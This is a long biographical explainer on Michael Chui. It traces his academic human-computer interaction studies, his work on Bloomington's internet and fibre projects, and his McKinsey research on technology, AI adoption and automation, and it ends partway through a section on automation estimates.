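# Michael Chui: from city chief information officer to McKinsey researcher on technology and work

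## Who is Michael Chui, and what did he study?

Michael Chui is a computer scientist and cognitive scientist who leads research on how new technologies affect business, the economy and society. He is a senior fellow at QuantumBlack, the artificial intelligence (AI) arm of the management consulting firm McKinsey, and works in San Francisco. He was previously a partner at the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), the firm's business and economics research arm, where he co-wrote widely cited reports on big data, automation and generative AI (AI that produces content such as text, images or code).

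McKinsey's biography, *Michael Chui*, lists his publications, from a 2009 article on making Web 2.0 work to an August 2026 report on the state of AI. Those in between cover robotics, biological technologies and the "internet of things", the network of everyday objects and machines fitted with sensors and connections. Most of this work concerns whole industries or economies, whereas his academic research concerned individual people at a screen, trying to find the right window or web page.

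### Stanford, IBM and Indiana

McKinsey lists Chui's degrees without dates. The dates below are self-reported and come from a copy of his LinkedIn profile from about 2019. The copy appears in *Michael Chui* on LittleSis, a website that maps ties among influential people.

According to that account, he attended Stanford University from 1986 to 1991 and earned a Bachelor of Science in symbolic systems, with departmental honours. Symbolic systems is Stanford's interdisciplinary degree in computer science, psychology, linguistics and philosophy. All four subjects deal with symbols, such as words, logical formulas or lines of code, and with how people and machines reason with them.

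He worked at IBM's Palo Alto Scientific Center from 1987 to 1990, while still an undergraduate, as a "supplemental staff member" on a software research team that developed a frame manager and an AI planning and scheduling system. In the AI of that period, a frame was a template for knowledge about some kind of thing. A frame for a factory machine, for example, might have slots for its location, its capacity and the jobs it can do. A frame manager stores these templates and looks things up in them. A planner works out which actions lead from the present situation to a goal, and a scheduler decides when each action happens and with what resources. The single line LittleSis has on the IBM system doesn't make clear what it planned or for whom.

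Chui then moved to Indiana University in Bloomington, where he studied for a master's degree in computer science from 1991 to 1994. His coursework covered information systems, AI, the analysis of algorithms, and automata and formal grammars (the mathematics of simple abstract machines and the rules that generate languages). From 1994 to 2002 he did a joint PhD in computer science and cognitive science, the study of how minds take in and use information. He also worked for most of those eight years, first running HoosierNet, a nonprofit internet provider, and then serving as chief information officer of the city of Bloomington, in charge of its computer systems.

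His co-author at Indiana was Andrew Dillon, whose doctorate was in psychology. Dillon was an associate professor of information science and cognitive science there from 1994 to 2001 and directed the master's programme in human-computer interaction, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Dr Andrew Dillon*. Human-computer interaction, a natural field for someone with Chui's two subjects, is the study of how people use computers and how designers can make them easier to use.

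### The zooming folder

When a user opened a folder on an Apple Macintosh in the 1990s, an outline grew quickly from the folder's icon to the edges of the new window. Closing the window played this zooming effect in reverse. Several writers on human-computer interaction had made the common-sense suggestion that the effect helps people see which window belongs to which folder. In *Who's zooming whom?*, Chui and Dillon (1997) tested this suggestion in two controlled experiments that compared people's performance with and without the effect.

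Overall, they found no statistically significant difference. By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time. A null result doesn't prove that the animation is useless, since an experiment can easily miss a small benefit. But the overall comparison was the most obvious test of the common-sense claim about users in general, and it did not support that claim.

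Chui and Dillon then went back to the data and found a highly significant interaction between the zooming effect and people's experience with the Macintosh, meaning that zooming affected experienced users differently from inexperienced ones. An average across all users can hide such a difference. As an invented example, if the animation made experienced users half a second faster and newcomers half a second slower, the average effect across two groups of equal size would be zero.

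Their explanation was that users may become "attuned" to the animation, learning with practice to pick up information that was on the screen all along. This conflicts with a popular argument that animation shifts work from thought to perception, so that the eye tracks the moving object and the user has nothing to figure out. If perception were enough, newcomers should benefit on the first day.

The evidence for the interaction is weaker than a planned test would provide, because the researchers did the analysis post hoc, after seeing the results. If the zooming effect makes no difference to anybody, a researcher who names one comparison beforehand and uses the 5 per cent threshold has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm. Someone who tries ten independent comparisons afterwards (by experience, age, sex and so on) has a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, that at least one will look significant.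 Readers can't judge how strong the evidence is unless they know how many comparisons the researcher tried.

If chance alone would produce an interaction of that size only once in a thousand times, ten attempts would still leave a false-alarm risk of only about 1 per cent, so "highly significant" does count in the paper's favour. But a small probability doesn't show that Macintosh experience caused the pattern. An experimenter can randomly assign the animation but not years of Macintosh experience. Long-time users may have differed from newcomers in age, occupation or general ease with computers, and any of those could have produced the pattern. A convincing follow-up would predict the interaction before collecting data. Better still, it would train a group of newcomers for some weeks and see whether the benefit appeared.

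Controlled tests of interface animation were scarce at the time, as Bederson and Boltman noted a year later in *Does Animation Help Users Build Mental Maps of Spatial Information?* (1998). Their experiment is a useful comparison because they made their predictions first. Twenty people explored two nine-member family trees by clicking from one photograph to the next. In one tree the view glided to the next person over one second; in the other it jumped. People then laid out the printed photographs from memory, and misplaced an average of 0.4 for the animated tree and 1.8 for the other. Bederson and Boltman found no significant difference in how fast people moved around the trees, how well they answered questions about them, or how satisfied they were. They analysed seven outcomes but accepted only results that chance would produce at most 1 per cent of the time. If the outcomes are treated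 as independent, this limits the risk of any false alarm to about 7 per cent, compared with 30 per cent at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

However, people who had the animated tree first did about equally well on both. Later evidence was more favourable to animation. Shanmugasundaram and Irani (2008) had people count the stops between subway lines on a zooming map, and those who saw animated transitions were twice as fast and made fewer errors overall.

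Neither experiment repeats Chui and Dillon's. In both, people had to keep track of where they were in a space too large to see all at once. That is harder than matching a window to a folder, and animation plausibly helps more with it. The later work therefore makes it likely that animation can help, but doesn't show that the Macintosh effect did. Bederson and Boltman did have a similar view of the role of experience, as they expected the ideal length of an animation to depend partly on how well the user knows the interface.

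### Four ways to write a query

After their study of windows, Chui and Dillon studied searching. The programme of the 1999 Midwest Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science Conference (MAICS) lists their paper, "Speed and Accuracy Using Four Boolean Query Systems", for 25 April. The conference was a modest venue, held on their own campus. In its *Call for Papers*, MAICS promised careful review of papers of four to eight pages and particularly encouraged graduate students. Dillon sat on the programme committee.

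A Boolean query combines search terms with AND, OR and NOT. Someone who wants pages about jaguars or leopards, but not about cars, could write "(jaguar OR leopard) AND NOT car". Most people find this hard, mainly because English speakers expect "and" and "or" to mean what they mean in conversation, according to the textbook *Modern Information Retrieval*. A person who asks a librarian for books on jaguars and leopards will be happy with a book on either animal, but a Boolean AND returns only books that mention both.

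Chui and Dillon asked whether some other notation would serve untrained users better. They compared four systems, two using text and two using graphics. Two of the four were procedural, meaning that the user lays out steps for the computer to follow. The other two were non-procedural, meaning that the user only describes what the computer should return. Based on users' speed and accuracy, the systems ranked as follows.

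| | Text | Graphics |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-procedural** | Boolean connectives (1st) | Venn diagrams (2nd) |
| **Procedural** | If-Then-Else (4th) | Filter-Flow (3rd) |

For the jaguar query, the If-Then-Else user would write something like "if the page mentions cars, reject it; otherwise, if it mentions jaguars, keep it; otherwise, if it mentions leopards, keep it." With Venn diagrams, the user selects a region of overlapping circles. Filter-Flow shows documents as water running through filters. Jaguars and leopards would be two filters side by side, and the water from both would then pass through a third filter that removes pages mentioning cars.

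Boolean connectives, the notation that everyone complained about, ranked first of the four, though that doesn't mean they were easy to use. The study found no overall trade-off between speed and accuracy. Text did better than graphics among the non-procedural systems, but graphics did better among the procedural ones, so the ranking doesn't show that either is better in general. Neither of the top two systems requires the user to spell out steps.

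An earlier study had been more favourable to Filter-Flow. Young and Shneiderman (1993), in *A Graphical Filter/Flow Representation of Boolean Queries*, designed the water-and-filters display to make AND, OR and NOT visible, and tested it on twenty people with no experience of Boolean queries. *Modern Information Retrieval* reports that they found improvements over standard Boolean syntax, whereas in Bloomington Filter-Flow came third. Chui and Dillon's other main finding may help explain the difference. Speed and accuracy varied significantly with the logical form of the query people had to produce, and the effect of that form depended on the system they were using. A display that suits one sort of query may be poor for another, so the overall winner depends partly on which queries the experimenter sets. Chui and Dillon hoped the results would help improve Boolean interfaces to web search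 engines, and Chui studied web search directly in his dissertation.

### The dissertation

Chui called it "I Still Haven't Found What I'm Looking For: Web Searching as Query Refinement", after the U2 song. Query refinement means changing a search request each time you see what it returns. For example, a person who searches for "jaguar" and gets pages about cars might add "animal", get pages about zoos, and then try "jaguar habitat".

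Hearst (2009), in *Query Reformulation*, a chapter of a book on search interfaces, describes a common strategy in which people start with a general query, look at a few results, change the query, and repeat until they are satisfied or give up. Seen this way, a first query that fails is an ordinary part of searching. This matters to designers because an engine that answers single queries well could still serve people badly if its page gives them no idea what to type next.

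According to LittleSis, the work had three parts. Chui compared the interfaces of web search engines in a usability study, in which researchers record how well people use competing designs. He also made structured observations of how people searched for information on the web. These observations fill a gap in the 1999 experiment, which could show how well people express a query they are given but not what they do when they must decide what to ask.

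In the third part he built alternative interfaces to Google, intended to make complex queries easier to enter. Google, founded in 1998, was still very new, and its plain search box left users to work out for themselves how to combine or exclude terms. This part is in some tension with the title, because people who search by refining arguably need more help with their second and third attempts than with writing an elaborate first one. But a refined query is often more complex, and a form that makes it easy to add a condition would help at every step.

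It is unclear whether Chui's versions helped. An abstract of the dissertation is hard to find online, and neither McKinsey nor LittleSis gives any results or names his advisers. Dillon may have supervised him, since they wrote two papers together, but Dillon's Indiana post ended in 2001, a year before Chui finished.

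## What did he do in Bloomington?

Bloomington is a college town of about 65,000 people. Chui ran the nonprofit internet provider HoosierNet there from 1995 to 1997, and the city government's computer systems from 1997 to 2001. Other people finished much of what he began, and the evidence for his role is better for some projects than for others.

### HoosierNet

HoosierNet's founders incorporated it in 1994 because they worried that Bloomington was too small a market to attract commercial internet providers, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *Local ISP going offline*. Service began in 1995. The LinkedIn profile on LittleSis lists Chui as founding executive director from that year.

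Residents could already go online through national services such as Prodigy and CompuServe, but they paid the telephone company as well as the service's hourly fee. Home computers at the time connected by modem over a phone call that lasted the whole session, and the call was long-distance if the nearest number was in another city. With invented prices of $3 an hour for the service and 10 cents a minute for the call, an hour online would cost $9, including $6 for the call. A provider with a local number removes the long-distance charge even if its own fee is no lower.

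McKinsey describes HoosierNet as a nonprofit cooperative, and Chui's profile mentions a "unique cooperative business model". Cooperatives normally belong to the people who use them, and HoosierNet called its customers members. It is unclear what was unique about the model or how much say the members had. The Monroe County Public Library housed HoosierNet's offices on its third floor as part of a long partnership. HoosierNet offered internet access, website hosting and free email accounts.

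Chui also credits HoosierNet with pioneering dial-up and broadband in Indiana. The broadband claim is hard to match to his time there, because HoosierNet introduced DSL, a fast connection over ordinary telephone wires, only in 2003, six years after he left. It may have sold another kind of fast connection in the 1990s.

HoosierNet kept growing in the late 1990s, even after commercial competitors arrived. From about 2003, however, it lost new customers to other companies' cheap DSL. HoosierNet sold DSL too, but national providers charged less than it needed to cover its costs. Its membership fell to about a thousand, and it closed on 1 September 2006 with five staff. David Ernst, then its executive director, said it had served its purpose. That seems fair, since the founders were right that residents needed a cheaper connection in 1994, but within a few years the market was big enough for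 commercial providers.

### A new city department

Until 1997, a division of the Utilities Department managed Bloomington's computers. On 29 July 1997, the city council passed the City of Bloomington's *Ordinance 97-33* (1997), which created a separate Information and Technology Services Department to run the city's information and data communication systems. The mayor would appoint its director and could dismiss them at any time.

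In the ordinance, the council attributed the old arrangement to "historical reasons" and noted that the city's use of information technology had grown dramatically. It expected a separate department to make every other department more productive and cost-efficient, though it gave no figures. The change at least ended the awkwardness of one department controlling a service that all the others needed.

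The ordinance created a "director", but Chui used the title of chief information officer (CIO). McKinsey describes him as the city's first, which is plausible because he started in the same year as the department. According to his profile, he had a staff of 15 and was responsible for all of the government's spending on information technology. They maintained systems for public safety, utilities, public works, and finance and accounting, among others. These systems had little in common technically, and a police system couldn't wait until morning for a repair, as an accounting system usually can. The department still maintains round-the-clock systems for police, fire and utilities, and now supports more than 680 workstations at over 40 sites, according to the City of Bloomington.

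### Linux in the back office

Chui's McKinsey biography says he "re-architected the enterprise architecture using open source technologies", meaning that he rebuilt the city's systems around software whose code anyone may read, change and share. A LinuxWorld article quoted in Linux Today's *A Tale of Two (Linux) Cities* supports this. It says that Bloomington had used Linux, the best-known open-source operating system, since 1999 to run most of its back office, the internal systems that the public rarely sees. Chui was midway through his time as CIO that year, so the move began while he was in charge, though it is harder to say how much of the design was his own.

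Bloomington was early, but Garden Grove, a California city of nearly 170,000, had done the same since 1995. The idea drew wide attention only in 2003, when Munich announced that it would move some 14,000 city employees to Linux. Munich's plan was also harder, because employees notice a new system on their own desks much more than one on a server.

Chui's successors took the city's open-source work further. The City of Bloomington announced that the Center for Digital Government, a research institute, had chosen the city's website as one of ten finalists from thousands of entries. Rick Dietz, a later head of the department, credited the site's open-source foundation. In 2012 Bloomington became the first government to serve as a mentoring organisation in Google's Summer of Code, a programme in which students write open-source software, according to the City of Bloomington (2012). Chui, who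 had left more than a decade earlier, can take credit for an early commitment that the city kept, but not for the later recognition or software.

### Public meetings on the web

Bloomington's public access channel, now called Community Access Television Services (CATS), has shown local government meetings live since 1974, five years before the national channel C-SPAN began, as Hiller notes in *The Story of CATS Community Access TV Services*. CATS is based in the same public library that housed HoosierNet. Because the city already had a steady source of video, putting meetings on the web mostly meant converting it, sending it out and storing it. Most internet video at the time was likewise reused from cable or closed-circuit television, as the analyst Mark Hardie observed in Nextgov's *Live Video Is Coming to a Local Government Site Near You* (1999).

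According to McKinsey's biography, Chui led a project that made Bloomington "the first community in the world" to offer both live and archived video of public meetings on the web. No independent source seems to confirm this, and the biography gives no launch date to compare with those of similar projects elsewhere.

Others were doing something similar at about the same time. Pappinen (1999) reported in *Swedish Local Government Evolves into e-Community* that by November 1999 the town of Bollnäs was broadcasting its monthly council meeting live on the internet, and residents could email questions during the session. Chui's claim could still be true, because it concerns the combination of live video and an archive. But the claim is narrow, since a town with only one of the two wouldn't count.

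The city itself has claimed less. The City of Bloomington's *Bloomington Information and Technology History Project Caps City Bicentennial* (2018), which announced a history of the city's information technology, mentions only the "early provision of web-based municipal services". The same announcement claims a world first for a colour television set made at a local factory, so the city was willing to make such claims. It seems safe to call Bloomington an early adopter of meeting video, and to treat "first in the world" as Chui's own claim.

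### The Digital Underground

On 11 May 2000 Mayor John Fernandez announced the Bloomington Digital Underground, a plan for a citywide fibre-optic network. Much of the cost of such a network comes from digging up streets, so the city planned to dig as little as possible. Whenever workers had a street or sidewalk open for repairs, the city would lay conduit, an empty pipe to hold cable later. It would then build a ring of conduit around the centre of town and install the fibre last, according to Nextgov's *Bloomington lays 'digital underground'*.

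The city had already begun the first step. In *Conduits installed for city's future*, Werth (2000) listed several streets where the city had laid conduit or was laying it, including Kirkwood Avenue and College Mall Road.

The programme had three goals:

- to stimulate competition among telecommunications companies, by making it cheaper for new ones to enter;
- to protect the streets and their appearance, by reducing the number of times anyone had to cut into them;
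- to meet the city's own needs, such as sharing data between buildings.

Chui described the plan as a strategy to attract technology companies to the area. He reasoned that information had driven the new economy, so "advanced telecommunications must be part of the infrastructure". A similar worry lay behind HoosierNet, that private investment would pass over a small town. But HoosierNet sold internet access itself, while the city would provide the pipes and leave private companies to sell the service.

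This works only if companies stay away because of the cost of digging. If they stay away because a town has too few customers, cheap conduit won't do much to attract them. The conduit could still be worth building to connect the city's own offices, which would need a network whether or not any company came.

The city needed $185,000 to start the ring. The council asked Chui to attend its 24 May discussion of the request, according to the City of Bloomington's *Notice and Agenda Bloomington Common Council Committee of the Whole* (2000). In June the council approved the money 7–0, with two members absent. The City of Bloomington's *Appropriation Ordinance 00-02* (2000) funded about three miles of conduit, at roughly $12 a foot.

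The money came from fees that cable television companies paid the city. Since 1996 the city had put these fees into a special fund, with 60 per cent for services such as televising meetings and 40 per cent for telecommunications infrastructure. By the end of 1999 the infrastructure share had grown to about $328,000, all of it unspent, according to accounts in the City of Bloomington's *Weekly Packet Memo* (2003). The city also built when it did because a private company, Kiva Telecom, was already building along a parallel route, and the two could share the cost of trenches.

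In November 2000 the council decided in the City of Bloomington's *Ordinance 00-45* (2000) that any income from the conduit would go back into infrastructure, up to 125 per cent of what the city had already appropriated for it. On the $185,000 alone, the limit would have been about $231,000. The city also drafted a request for $60,000 to design a second phase, but never introduced it.

### What his successors built

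Chui left in 2001 and joined McKinsey. By April 2002 Gregory Volan was CIO and half of the loop was complete, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *Council debates fiber-optic plan*. Volan wanted $600,000 for the second phase. Council members liked the technology but worried about who would set policy for it, and six of the eight present put off the decision. They must have approved funding later, because the city spent or committed about $678,000 on the network that year.

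By the end of September 2003 the total had reached about $962,000. The council had approved $185,000 of this, or 19 per cent, in Chui's time. His successors therefore oversaw most of the spending, but they followed a plan whose goals and sequence dated from his tenure.

Fibre now linked the four main city buildings. In October 2003 the council adopted the City of Bloomington's *Resolution 03-28* (2003), which set rules for who else could use the fibre. The city could lease spare conduit and fibre to telecommunications companies, public bodies and some nonprofits. It could not sell service to ordinary businesses or households, because it did not want to compete with the companies it hoped to attract.

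The ring attracted few takers. In April 2004, five of its six conduits were empty, according to minutes of the City of Bloomington's *Bloomington Digital Underground Advisory Committee* (2004). Volan suggested about $200,000 as a possible price for the whole ring, based on an early construction cost of $5 a foot. Michael Pauly of Fastwire, a local internet company, thought this was too high, especially as Fastwire would also have to pay to install the fibre. He doubted that more than three companies would be interested in such a small market.

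The deal with Kiva, by then renamed Ion, also made it harder to open the ring to competitors. It had reduced the cost of building the ring, but Ion and the city jointly owned parts of three conduits, and the contract restricted what the city could do with its own conduits until some of the shared ones were sold.

Banta (2015) reported in *Mayoral candidates sharply divided on broadband* that the city spent more than $1.2 million on the initial ring between 1999 and 2005. In 2007 the network connected all the major city buildings, the school district's headquarters, the library and several county offices, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *Fiber-optic network connects city government buildings*. The newspaper reported that the network was 5.4 miles long, while Volan in 2004 and Dietz in 2015 both put it at about eight. The sources may have been measuring different things.

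Dietz said in 2007 that the ring had cost less than having AT&T build the same network, and that every road rebuilt since 1999 had conduit and fibre beneath it. This suggests the programme met the city's own needs fairly well. It gave much less support to Chui's main argument, because no commercial business was using the network yet. Dietz believed that the network's existence alone pushed other providers to compete harder, which is possible but hard to check.

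Under a later agreement, a private company, Hoosier Networks, gained access to roughly 17 miles of the spare conduit for a new fibre network, which must reach at least 85 per cent of Bloomington, according to the B Square Bulletin.

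## How did he become a McKinsey Global Institute partner, and what does he do now?

Chui joined McKinsey around 2002 and became a consultant to high-tech, media and telecommunications companies. McKinsey lists strategy, product development, mergers and information technology among the subjects he advised on. He later moved into research. The firm gives no dates for his posts, so the best evidence of when he held each one is his title at the time of an interview or report.

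### Consultant, partner, senior fellow

In August 2009 McKinsey Quarterly, the firm's business magazine, interviewed him as a consultant in the San Francisco office. He was already doing research by then. That November, SiliconANGLE's *McKinsey’s Michael Chui* (2009) said he served technology and telecom clients and co-led studies of long-term technology trends.

By May 2013 he was a principal at MGI, although CMSWire's *Open data is worth $3 trillion, new McKinsey report claims* called him a senior fellow there later that year. "Principal" was then McKinsey's name for the lower of its two grades of partner, so his later title of partner probably reflects a change in the firm's vocabulary more than a promotion. He was still an MGI partner in November 2021. By August 2026 he was a senior fellow at QuantumBlack.

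### How a report is made

McKinsey's partners pay for MGI's research and no client commissions it, so an outside company can't buy a favourable conclusion. But McKinsey itself has a financial interest in many of the subjects because it sells advice on them.

A report that McKinsey published under its own name, not MGI's, shows the division of labour most clearly. In *The Internet of Things*, Chui, Collins and Patel (2021) wrote that they had led the work. Two colleagues directed the research team, which included eight other people, and more than 400 McKinsey employees contributed time and expertise. Only the three leaders are listed as authors. A partner's name on such a report means that he led the research and is responsible for its conclusions, but he is unlikely to have done most of the calculations.

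Chui and his two co-authors said that nobody had commissioned or sponsored the report, which estimated the value of the Internet of Things. But the co-authors also helped run McKinsey's Internet of Things consulting business, which had served more than 350 large clients.

### Web 2.0 and big data

The first publication on Chui's McKinsey list, *Six ways to make Web 2.0 work*, was close to his academic work on how people use software. Chui, Miller and Roberts (2009) tried to explain why companies often struggled to get employees to use "Web 2.0" tools, such as blogs, wikis and social networks, whose users supply the content. McKinsey had studied more than 50 early adopters over two years. In a separate survey, as many executives were dissatisfied with the tools as were satisfied.

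One of the six recommendations was to build the tools into people's daily work. The McKinsey Quarterly article describes a professional-services firm that asked employees to contribute to a wiki on top of their usual tasks. Enthusiasts contributed at first, then lost interest. Google's engineers, by contrast, used blogs and wikis to report progress on their projects. Another recommendation was to appeal to people's wish for recognition, because pressure tended to backfire. One web company that counted wiki posts in performance reviews got enough posts, but they were generally poor.

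These cases make the advice plausible, but they are weak evidence for it. The authors don't say how many companies followed all six recommendations and failed anyway.

In May 2011 MGI published *Big Data*, by James Manyika, Chui and colleagues, about collections of data too large for ordinary database software. The team studied five areas in depth: US health care, US retail, Europe's public sector, global manufacturing and personal location data. For each, they identified ways to use data and estimated how much money these could save or earn. Their estimate for US health care was more than $300 billion a year, about two-thirds of it from lower spending. They warned that by 2018 the United States could be short of 140,000 to 190,000 people with deep analytical skills.

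The $300 billion was an estimate of potential that depended on hospitals, insurers and others using data well, which makes it hard to test. If the savings never appear, the estimate may have been too high, or the health system may have used data poorly.

Two reports in 2013 took a similar approach. *Disruptive technologies* covered 12 technologies and estimated their combined potential impact at $14 trillion to $33 trillion a year in 2025, according to an extract in The Living Library. The extract calls this estimate "neither predictive nor comprehensive".

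The other report covered open data, which is machine-readable information that its owners, particularly governments, make available to others. Manyika, Chui and colleagues estimated in *Open data* that it could add more than $3 trillion a year. According to CMSWire, they studied seven sectors, which were education, transportation, consumer products, electricity, oil and gas, health care and consumer finance. Adding the big data and open data totals together could double-count some gains, such as a hospital's savings from analysing public health records.

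### Checking the Internet of Things forecast

Chui first wrote about the Internet of Things in March 2010, with Markus Löffler and Roger Roberts. Five years later, MGI did a much larger study. Bughin, Chui and Manyika (2015) explained in *An executive's guide to the Internet of Things* that the researchers had analysed more than 150 uses across the world economy. They grouped these uses into nine settings, such as factories, homes, cities and vehicles, and estimated their potential economic impact in 2025 at $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion a year.

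The value of each use depended on three things:

- scale, the size of the cost or revenue that the technology could affect;
- impact, how much the technology changes that cost or revenue for someone who uses it;
- adoption, the share of potential users who have it fully in place, not just in a pilot.

As an invented example, suppose the world's factories spend $1 trillion a year on maintenance. If sensors cut a factory's maintenance bill by 10 per cent, and 30 per cent of factories use them, the value is $1 trillion × 0.10 × 0.30, or $30 billion a year. If only 15 per cent of factories use them, the value falls to $15 billion, even though the sensors work just as well.

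The totals include consumer surplus, the difference between what people would have been willing to pay and what they paid. The totals are therefore not sales figures or contributions to GDP.

In 2021 Chui, Collins and Patel repeated the exercise with the same method and newer information. They lowered most of the figures, as the table shows (in trillions of dollars a year).

| | 2015 estimate | 2021 estimate |
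|---|---|---|
| **Total in 2020** | 1.1–3.6 | 0.74–1.6 |
| **Total in 2025** | 3.9–11.1 | 2.8–6.3 |
| **Factories in 2025** | 1.2–3.7 | 0.69–1.75 |
| **Homes in 2025** | 0.20–0.35 | 0.28–0.52 |

The top of the 2025 range fell by 44 per cent and the bottom by 28 per cent. Chui and colleagues attributed three-quarters of the fall at the top to slower adoption and the rest to smaller benefits per use. The technology was mostly good enough, but 70 per cent of manufacturers had been unable to get beyond pilots. Self-driving vehicles had also been harder to introduce than expected, for technical and regulatory reasons. Homes did better than forecast, partly because use of robotic vacuum cleaners and similar devices in developed countries rose from 3 to 10 per cent.

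The report's assessment of the 2015 forecast was somewhat generous. It put the value captured in 2020 at $1.6 trillion, "in the lower end of the range" from 2015. But $1.6 trillion is the top of the report's own range for 2020, and the bottom, $0.74 trillion, is below the entire 2015 range. Elsewhere it gives $1.3 trillion. The 2015 forecast therefore either just included the outcome or was too high altogether.

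In the earlier *Disruptive technologies* (2013), MGI had estimated the value of the Internet of Things at $2.7 trillion to $6.2 trillion a year in 2025, almost exactly the same as the 2021 estimate. The 2013 and 2015 studies may have counted different uses, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, the extra detail in the 2015 study doesn't seem to have made it more accurate.

In their 2015 guide for executives, Bughin and colleagues anticipated the main obstacle, "organizational misalignment," and listed it with technical problems and cybersecurity as three challenges companies would face. They knew that companies might be slow to change but seem to have underestimated how slow they would be.

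The 2021 figures are also estimates, based on experts' judgements of adoption and impact. They assume rapid growth, since going from the 2020 range to the 2025 range would take about 31 per cent a year. Although 2025 is over, nobody can simply look up the answer, because national accounts don't record consumer surplus. The authors deserve credit for publishing a large downward revision and saying which assumptions had failed. Few forecasters do this, and it's more useful than a new forecast alone.

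### Co-authors and interviews

Manyika was Chui's most important co-author in these years. They co-wrote the big data, disruptive technologies, open data and Internet of Things reports. Manyika helped lead MGI until 2022, when he joined Google as senior vice president for technology and society. Jacques Bughin, a McKinsey partner in Brussels, worked on the big data and Internet of Things research and later studied the economics of AI.

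Chui's other regular co-authors worked with him mainly on jobs and AI. Mehdi Miremadi co-wrote MGI's January 2017 automation report, and Susan Lund co-wrote its study of workforce transitions later that year. Anu Madgavkar led a 2019 report on women and automation, to which Chui contributed. Lareina Yee co-wrote the 2023 report on generative AI and the 2025 survey on the state of AI (McKinsey, 2025).

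He has also worked on subjects far from computing. He co-wrote a 2020 MGI report on advances in biology and interviewed Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of gene editing, in June 2020. His McKinsey page lists 28 episodes of the podcast *Forward Thinking*, from May 2021 to January 2024. His guests included the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Diane Coyle, and Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the head of the World Trade Organization.

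Outside the firm, he sits on the board of the James Irvine Foundation, a California grant-maker, and on the advisory board of the Asia Society of Northern California. He is also a member of the Council on Foreign Relations. The latest talk listed on his McKinsey page was about generative AI, at the DLD conference in January 2024.

### The state of AI surveys

Much of Chui's recent work has been on McKinsey's annual survey of how organisations use AI. The survey resembles his early research on Web 2.0, for which McKinsey also surveyed executives every year. McKinsey's *Business and Web 2.0* calls him "one of the drivers" of that research.

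The latest edition, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), came out in August 2026 and draws on an online survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, run from 4 May to 8 June. The researchers weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP, so that a large economy with few respondents would still count for a lot. Chui is the third of three lead authors.

The clearest change was in the use of AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Among respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27 per cent the year before. Scaling meant that the organisation had gone beyond experiments and pilots. For smaller organisations, the figure stayed at about 22 per cent.

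About 600 of the respondents came from large organisations. In a random sample of that size, chance would usually move the 40 per cent figure by no more than 4 points either way, so a rise of 13 points is probably real. But the sample wasn't necessarily random, and people who answer a McKinsey survey about AI may work for organisations that are unusually keen on it. The percentages are also shares of respondents, not of companies.

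The survey found much less change in profits. Of the respondents who use AI in their work, 80 per cent said it had improved their own productivity. Only 37 per cent said AI had added anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as in 2025. Dan Tinkoff, the survey report's first author, explained this gap in McKinsey's *Four perspectives on what matters now in AI*. He said an AI tool can speed up an existing task, but redesigning the whole workflow can change the economics of the process.

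That is plausible, because an employee who saves half an hour a day raises the company's profit only if the company sells more or spends less as a result. But the two percentages are hard to compare, because both come from people's impressions. Employees can misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and many don't know what affects their employer's profits. Many respondents were also senior. Of the roughly 1,500 people who answered the question about their own work, 654 were top executives and only 195 had no management role.

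Costs may also help explain the gap. About one respondent in five said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. In his commentary, Chui noted that the price of a token, the small unit of text by which AI companies charge, had fallen, but organisations' use of tokens had risen even faster, especially for writing software and complex reasoning. He thought these uses had proved their value, so he expected organisations to keep spending while they learned to control the cost.

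Tinkoff and colleagues looked for lessons among the 6 per cent of respondents who attributed at least 5 per cent of earnings to AI and called its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of these "high performers" said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. This doesn't establish that redesign raises profits, because there were only 92 high performers and the same person reported both the practice and the result. Someone enthusiastic about AI might overstate both. McKinsey also sells help with such redesigns.

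The survey is most useful when researchers can check one year's answers against the next. In 2025, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14 per cent said it had done so. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern, so a change in who responded can't easily explain the gap.

The share predicting a reduction in the coming year still rose, to 39 per cent. If that figure is too high by the same proportion as before, about 17 per cent will report a reduction in 2027. But one year's error is a weak guide, especially when organisations are adopting more capable systems.

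## What has he found and argued about AI, jobs and risk?

Chui is best known for estimating how much of the world's paid work machines could do. By February 2016 he put the share at 45 per cent, according to the title of a Bloomberg interview listed by McKinsey. In January 2017 he and his MGI colleagues published a fuller global study, *Harnessing automation for a future that works*. Later reports kept its basic method but changed many of its numbers.

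### Counting activities instead of jobs

Earlier researchers had often judged whole occupations. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that 47 per cent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) looked at the tasks that individual workers do and estimated 9 per cent. Most jobs combine tasks that machines do well with tasks they do badly, so the estimates depend heavily on how researchers account for that mix.

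MGI's method had four steps:

1. Divide about 800 occupations into some 2,000 work activities, such as greeting customers or processing data.
2. Rate each activity against 18 human capabilities, including recognising patterns, understanding language, sensing emotion and handling objects. An activity counts as automatable if existing technology reaches the level it needs on every relevant capability.
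3. Weight the activities by the working time people spend on them. The result is the technical automation potential.
4. Estimate when employers would actually adopt the technology.

A hotel receptionist who works 40 hours a week illustrates the first three steps. The hours and ratings are invented.

| Activity | Hours | Hardest requirement | Automatable in 2017? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking payments and updating bookings | 14 | Retrieving information | Yes |
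| Answering guests' questions | 8 | Understanding language | No |
| Calming upset guests | 10 | Sensing emotion | No |
| Carrying luggage and tidying the lobby | 8 | Handling varied objects | No |

The technical potential is 14 out of 40 hours, or 35 per cent. Suppose a country has 100,000 such receptionists and 300,000 care workers, and the potential for care workers is 10 per cent. If everyone works the same hours, the combined figure is about 16 per cent, which is closer to the care workers' figure because there are more of them.

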